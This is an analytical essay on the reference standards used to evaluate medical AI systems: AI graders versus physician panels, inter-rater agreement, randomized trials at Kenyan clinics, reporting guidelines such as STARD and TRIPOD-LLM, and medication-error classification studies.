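AI graders can mark thousands of answers in the time a panel needs for a few dozen. How well they agree with physicians depends on the task. In NOHARM, the grader matches a system's advice to options that specialists have already rated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI grader to compare proposed diagnoses with published ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) used models to check clinical notes from Nairobi for clinician errors.

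| Task | Kappa, AI grader and physicians | Kappa, two physicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Match advice to rated options** (Wu and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| **Compare a diagnosis with the published one** (Nori and colleagues) | 0.70 for AI answers, 0.87 for physicians' answers | Not reported |
| **Find errors in history-taking from notes** (Korom and colleagues) | 0.28 (GPT-4.1), 0.31 (o3) | 0.26 |

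AI graders do well when someone has already decided what a correct answer contains, but much worse when they have to judge quality themselves, the way physicians do. Different models may also disagree with each other. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which Krippendorff's alpha between AI graders was only about 0.04 for absolute scores, although each grader was consistent with itself.

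In the Nairobi study, the models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, but this doesn't make the models better judges. Suppose each physician independently gives the most common answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two physicians then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. A grader that always gives the most common answer agrees with each physician on 80%, even though it is wrong whenever that answer is wrong.

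A grader that works from a panel's list also repeats the list's mistakes. If the panel overlooks a contraindicated drug, the grader will mark down every system that reports it, and checking the grader against the panel can't reveal the problem. A grader that grades without a list can make the same mistakes as the systems it marks. Wu and colleagues tried graders from different companies to guard against favouritism, and OpenAI's models still did best when Claude or Gemini marked them.

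### Cases with a known diagnosis

Some questions have answers that don't depend on a panel's opinion. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system started with little information about a simulated patient, asked questions, ordered tests and named a diagnosis.

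The hardest set contained 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's diagnostic system identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians scored 36% when they had textbooks and online references, and 22% when they didn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

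If a panel of these physicians had written the answer key for the hardest cases, the key would probably have been wrong for most of them, and the system's correct answers would have been marked wrong. The study could show that the system did better than the physicians it was compared with because it used a published diagnosis as the standard.

Opinion still affects the marking. In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues counted an answer as correct if an AI judge gave it at least four out of five on a scale written by physicians. A four meant the core disease was right and treatment would be largely unchanged. When a participant ordered a test that the published case did not mention, another model generated a plausible result. Physicians checked 508 of that model's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

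The *Science* study did not include teams of specialists, and it could not show whether patients would have received better treatment. The hardest cases were journal cases with a settled diagnosis, so they provide little evidence about patients whose illness is never clearly diagnosed.

Most medication judgements cannot be checked against anything like a published diagnosis, because they concern a decision rather than a disease. The woman can take only one dose of metformin, 1 g or 2 g a day, so nobody can see how she would have fared on the other. A few narrower questions have definite answers, such as whether two branded products contain the same drug or whether several tablets together exceed the licensed maximum.

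### Prescribing rules

An explicit rule can also replace a panel's verdict on an individual patient. For example, a computer can flag every patient who takes metformin with an eGFR below 30. Two researchers who apply the rule to the same data will get the same answer, and a persuasive argument from an AI system cannot change it.

Experts write the rules, though, so their opinions shape the verdicts before any case is judged. The woman's eGFR is 32, so the rule above would pass her prescription, while one based on the European dose limit would flag it. Rules also don't account for circumstances that nobody wrote into them, which is one reason the clinician in the NHS study rejected 30% of the hazards computer searches found.

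Rules cover only part of good care. Penda Health, the clinic network in the Nairobi study, had earlier added decision trees for common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to more than 90%, but Korom and colleagues report that significant gaps remained in history-taking, diagnosis and patient management.

A test based on rules can show that a system makes known, well-defined errors, but not that it knows more than the experts who wrote the rules, because a simple program that looked up the rules would get full marks. A system that broke a rule for a good reason would lose marks.

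### Trials in practice

Researchers can also give clinicians an AI tool and see what happens to patients. Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits and alert them to possible errors. The study randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at 15 Penda clinics to receive the tool. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

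These error counts came from a panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. They rated history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. About three-quarters of the visits had only one rating. For the 1,387 visits with two ratings, kappa for whether there was an error ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, despite training and worked examples.

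Inconsistent raters tend to make a real difference look smaller, as long as they are equally inconsistent in both groups. Suppose a tool cuts the true error rate from 40% to 30% of visits, a 25% reduction. Raters who recognize 80% of the visits with errors and wrongly fault 20% of the visits without errors would report rates of 44% and 38%, a reduction of only 14%.

Bias is a greater concern, because the physicians saw only the notes. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't record the answer would have looked careless to them. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study notes written with it were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group.

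GPT-4.1 and o3 also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%). They may have been more consistent than the physicians, but they may also have favoured the kind of notes the tool encouraged, because they are OpenAI models, like the one behind the tool. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

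The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit from the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with it and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant and only about 38% of patients answered. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. Most of the patients who answered felt better anyway, so how they felt was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment.

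Outcome measures can even make bad care look good. Patients given drugs that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose drugs were all judged appropriate (12.3%). A study that counted staying with the clinic as success would have favoured unnecessary prescriptions.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested an almost identical tool in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure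 were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports the experts' ratings in its headline. Better decisions may eventually help patients in ways that a two-week trial can't detect, but the tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. The outcome also depended partly on opinion, because experts decided which events counted as treatment failures.

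A trial also tests whether clinicians follow the advice. In a review of 1,000 urgent alerts, experts judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only 19.5%. A model that knew far more than the clinicians could still show no benefit if they ignored its advice. The trial can show what happened when these clinics introduced the tool, but not whether any particular piece of advice was right.

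The necessary trial may be impractically large when the harm is rare. Suppose halving the metformin dose would cut lactic acidosis from 17 to 8.5 cases per 100,000 patient-years. A trial would have to follow about 277,000 patients in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### When should a new standard replace the old one?

White, Langendam and colleagues found little guidance on this question in their scoping review, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, published in August 2026. Only 13 of the 5,396 studies screened were relevant. The review derives four steps from them: define the purpose of the standard, show that the current one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and decide whether adopting a new one would improve patient care.

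The right standard depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A hospital can use rules to check whether a system catches forbidden drug combinations, but it needs a trial to find out whether the system will make patients safer.

Researchers can show that a panel is imperfect by planting errors in the vignettes and counting how many it misses. Disagreement from a model, however capable, is not enough. Suppose they plant 100 errors. The panel finds 85, a model finds 97, and both find 83. The model has then found 14 errors that the panel missed, and the panel has found two that the model missed, a split that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). This would be a good reason to let the model search for errors of these kinds, but not to let it decide the metformin case.

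Comparing the candidates on the woman's three problems shows why one standard is unlikely to replace a panel completely:

| | Clarithromycin with simvastatin | Metformin 2 g a day | Omeprazole, no recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribing rule** | Settles it | Depends on the regulator | Can flag the missing reason |
| **This patient's outcome** | Probably no harm, despite the error | Probably no harm, whatever the right dose | Can't show whether she needed it |
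| **Randomized trial** | Would knowingly expose patients to a contraindicated combination | Needs hundreds of thousands of patients | Can compare stopping with continuing in similar patients |
| **Experts who check the evidence** | Settles it | Shows the range of opinion | Shows what information is missing |

White and colleagues found six studies on establishing a standard for a specific condition, and five of them used a composite, which combines several sources of evidence. A medication test could also do this, using rules for clear contraindications, planted errors to measure recall, and experts for whatever remains. A model could propose problems for the experts to check, as long as nobody used the resulting list to evaluate that model.

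The last step is to check whether the new standard would improve a decision. If it only raises every system's score by five points, a hospital would still buy the same system. The case for replacing the old labels is much stronger if they favour a system that misses dangerous errors.

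## What should a study report about its panel?

Readers need to know how a panel produced its labels to decide whether those labels need replacing, but researchers often leave this out. About a fifth of the studies in the review by Kellerhuis and colleagues did not make clear how the panel reached its labels. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a 2026 review, found 33 studies that scored a model against human labels. Clinicians supplied the labels in 22, trained non-experts such as medical students supplied them in ten, and one study gave no details about its annotators.

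### What the guidelines cover

Reporting guidelines list what authors should disclose, while appraisal tools help reviewers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. The main reporting guideline for diagnostic tests is STARD, last updated in 2015 and endorsed by more than 300 journals. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* recommends it for any study that evaluates a test against a clinical reference standard.

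Under STARD, authors should describe the reference standard "in sufficient detail to allow replication" and explain why they chose it. They should also state whether the people who applied it had seen the results of the test under evaluation, and how they handled indeterminate results, which would include cases where the panel could not agree. But STARD has no separate items for the panel's size, its level of agreement or how it settled disputes. An author might therefore report only a "consensus of three experts", which is too little detail for anyone to repeat the procedure. STARD also calls for a table of test results against reference results, which a study of free-text answers can't complete without a count of true negatives.

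*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the 2021 plan for an AI version of STARD, argued that the original did not address the specific challenges of AI. The new guideline, STARD-AI, appeared in September 2025. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) warns that STARD-AI's length could put authors off and that it lacks detailed instructions for them. STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy, so it only partly fits a study in which the system must also recommend a remedy.

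TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for language models in health care, is more specific about the people who set the labels. Authors should report the labelling instructions, the number of annotators and their experience, how much of the data more than one person labelled, and how well the annotators agreed. If judging the outcome requires interpretation, they should also report the assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement. These reporting items do not specify when to measure agreement, so a study could report the near-perfect agreement its panel reached after discussion. They also do not require authors to report how many labels were disputed.

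Huo (2025) presents the CHART statement, a 12-item checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The checklist drew on a survey of 531 people and meetings of a 48-member panel. One item covers how researchers evaluated the chatbot's performance, but the checklist is for health advice in general and wasn't designed for panels that list drug problems.

QUADAS-2, published in 2011, has been the usual tool for appraising diagnostic studies. One of its questions is "Is the reference standard likely to correctly classify the target condition?" A reviewer can't answer that about a panel without knowing who its members were and how often they disagreed. Another question is whether the people who applied the standard knew the test's results, as the clinician in the NHS study did.

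QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now judge the risk of bias separately for each estimate instead of once for the whole study. This suits medication-error evaluations because a panel's omissions distort precision and recall differently.

### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration gives companies more detailed advice in its guidance, first issued in 2012, on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. When the reference standard depends on clinicians' judgement, companies should report how many clinicians set the labels, their qualifications and experience, and the instructions and patient information they received. Companies should also explain how they combined the clinicians' answers and allowed for inconsistencies. The clinicians who set the labels should not also be readers in the test.

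Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, goes further. When clinicians set the labels, companies should assess how much the clinicians disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Companies should also discuss the uncertainty in the reference standard and say how they handled unclear cases.

These recommendations are for companies that want to market a device, and they do not bind researchers who publish in a journal. Some software that only advises clinicians falls outside the FDA's device rules. Still, the advice fits medication panels well, and researchers could follow most of it in one page of a supplement.

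### Nine things to report

Together, the guidelines and the problems that arise in medication tests suggest a short list:

1. **Members and qualifications.** Readers need to know whose standards the labels reflect. Researchers should also say whether any member helped to build the system, because that person's habits may be in both the system and the labels.
2. **Information shown.** The choice of guideline can change a label, as with the metformin, and members who receive the author's answer key may check only the errors it lists.
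3. **Blinding to AI output.** Members who have seen the system's answer may stay close to it.
4. **Independence of first judgements.** Two matching answers are weaker evidence if the second person had seen the first.
5. **Rule for settling disagreement.** A vote, a discussion and a third expert can produce different labels from the same first answers.
6. **Agreement before adjudication.** This shows how hard the task was and gives readers something to compare the system's score with.
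7. **Number of disputed cases.** If the third expert decided 30 of 91 labels, that person's views matter far more than if the number was three.
8. **Treatment of unmatched flags.** Readers need to know whether anyone reviewed these flags, and whether every participant's flags got the same review.
9. **Individual ratings.** Other researchers can use them to try a different voting rule, find an unusually strict member or calculate soft labels.

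### Averages without agreement

A small vignette test shows why the individual ratings matter. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical model and compares it with five junior doctors in their first or second year after graduation. Clinicians wrote 30 vignettes, each with at least one medication-safety problem, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. Two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

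The model's mean score for medical correctness was 4.73 and the doctors' was 4.53, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.23). For medication safety, consistency with guidelines and clinical usefulness, the model's median score was 5 and the doctors' was 4 (p < 0.001 for each).

Ding and colleagues averaged the three experts' ratings but don't report how well the experts agreed. Suppose the pharmacist gave the model 5 and the doctors 3 in every vignette, while both senior clinicians gave each answer a 4. The model would average 4.33 and the doctors 3.67. Over 30 vignettes that difference would be highly significant, although two of the three experts saw no difference. The statistical test accounts for chance differences between vignettes, but not for the possibility that another pharmacist would have rated the answers differently.

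The panel had no reference list, so the study can't give the share of problems that each side found. The rating form has an item on consistency with current guidelines but doesn't name any, so each expert could apply a different one. The experts weren't told whose answers they were reading, but a model's style might have revealed the source, and the paper doesn't mention rewriting the answers in a common format.

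In the published example, a 68-year-old woman taking digoxin, a heart drug, sees everything tinged yellow, a classic sign of digoxin poisoning. Her potassium is low, and she takes other drugs that can make the poisoning worse. Because the question asks which drugs may have triggered "the toxicity event", it tests whether someone can explain a drug problem they have been told about, which is easier than noticing one on a ward.

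The paper describes its training data in more detail. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed training questions and explanations, and at least two licensed clinicians approved each item that was kept. Nearly half of the reviewers (47%) were in their first or second year of residency, the same level as the doctors the model was later compared with. The paper reports that reviewers removed 3% of items, but the number of items fell 14%, from 362,130 candidates to 311,088. The two figures may describe different stages of the review.

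### What 96% can mean

*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, on 200 real incident reports from the Västmanland region of Sweden. The model classified each report by whether it concerned a medication error. Two hospital pharmacists independently classified the same reports, and the model matched their classification on 192 (96%).

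In five of the eight mismatches, only the model called the report medication-related, and in the other three only the pharmacists did. The main text doesn't say how many of the 200 reports the pharmacists considered medication-related. The same eight mismatches could therefore mean very different things:

| Reports the pharmacists called medication-related | Model's recall | Model's precision | Kappa | Score for always giving the more common answer |
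|---|---|---|---|---|
| **11 of 200** | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 94.5% |
| **100 of 200** | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 50% |
| **190 of 200** | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 95% |

Medication errors make up 5–6% of incidents in the region, so a random sample would roughly match the first row. If the sample was random, the model missed more than a quarter of the medication errors. But Krifors and colleagues call the 200 reports "medication error reports", so the sample may have been closer to the last row.

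The model also sorted the reports into categories such as prescribing, dispensing and administration, and matched the experts on 153 of 200 (76.5%). That would be an excellent result if the two pharmacists agreed on 78% of reports, but a poor one if they agreed on 95%. The main text doesn't include their rate of agreement or how they settled any differences. For an earlier set of 2,434 reports, which the team used to design the instructions, pharmacists resolved disagreements through discussion.

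Those instructions included rules of thumb from experienced hospital pharmacists that nobody had written down before. Including them is a sensible way to make a useful tool, but it also teaches the model local habits. If the two pharmacists who labelled the 200 reports had helped to write the instructions, or worked in the same department, some of the 96% would reflect shared conventions. Pharmacists elsewhere might agree with the model less often.

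Krifors and colleagues conclude that language models can classify these reports with performance "matching or surpassing that of human experts". The study can't show that a model surpassed the experts, because a model that was right where the pharmacists were wrong would have been scored as incorrect. When the team reviewed the mismatches, it considered both answers reasonable for a technical fault that could have led to a medication error.

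### Five studies compared

The table applies the list to these two studies and to three from earlier sections: the Singapore vignettes of Ong and colleagues, the paediatric cases of Abu-Farha and colleagues and the NHS study by Normand and colleagues. "Not reported" means that the information is in neither the paper nor its supplement, while "not in main text" means only that it is missing from the article.

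| | Singapore | Paediatric | NHS | SafeMed-R1 | Swedish reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members and qualifications** | Board-certified pharmacists, and physicians, with over ten years' experience; panel size not in main text | Four specialists, one for each field | One clinician with expertise in medication safety | Two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist | Two hospital pharmacists with special training |
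| **Information shown** | Error scenarios; reference works not in main text | Cases; whether the key was attached not in main text | Same patient record as the system | Answers and a rating form; any model answers not reported | Incident reports; instructions not in main text |
| **Blinding to AI output** | Not in main text | Yes, review came before the AI test | No | Rated the output without knowing its source | Not in main text |
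| **Independent first judgements** | Not in main text | One reviewer per case | One reviewer | Yes | Yes |
| **Rule for disagreement** | Third member decides | Authors decide after checking guidelines | Not applicable | Ratings averaged | Not in main text |
| **Agreement before adjudication** | Not in main text | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not reported | Not in main text |
| **Disputed cases** | Not in main text | 17 of 60 queried, 12 changed | Not applicable | Not reported | Not in main text |
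| **Unmatched flags** | Lower precision; no second review in main text | False positives in error-free cases | Clinician judges each one | No reference list | Mismatches examined, score unchanged |
| **Individual ratings** | Sample data online; participant data on request | Data on request | Examples of failures published | Not reported | Data not public; access by request |

Three of the five studies had at least two experts judge each case, but none of these three gives a figure for agreement between the experts in its main text. In the other two, a single reviewer judged each case, so there was no agreement to measure.

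A study can report its panel fully and still have a weak one. The NHS study reports that it used a single, unblinded clinician, but that design is still weaker than two independent experts. Full reporting does let readers check individual verdicts, such as the one on the statin in the NHS study and the rejection of five queries by Abu-Farha and colleagues.

### What full reporting costs

Most of the list is easy to report, because the researchers already know who the members were, what they saw and how they settled disputes. Agreement before adjudication is also easy to report if the team saves the members' first ratings, but those ratings are lost if members overwrite them during discussion.

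A study with one reviewer would need more expert time to measure agreement. In the NHS study, a second clinician could have judged a random 50 of the 277 patients. If the two had agreed on 80% of them, the margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish good agreement from poor, but not 80% from 88%. Restricted access to the records may have made even this difficult.

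Releasing the cases has more serious drawbacks. Real records contain private information, and Swedish law restricts access to the incident reports. Invented vignettes avoid that problem, but once they are online with their answers, future models may train on them and score well without being better at medication review. Researchers can keep some private for later tests. Publishing individual ratings could also embarrass a panel member, especially on a panel of three named people, so a study may need to give each member a code and leave out identifying details.

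Researchers can still release the numbers without the cases. If SafeMed-R1's panel rated one answer from the model and one from the doctors for each vignette, its complete ratings would be 720 numbers, which fit in a small spreadsheet. They would show whether all three experts preferred the model's advice on medication safety or only one did. The Swedish study would need only four counts to show how well its pharmacists agreed on what was a medication error: the reports that both called medication-related, that neither did, that only the first did, and that only the second did.
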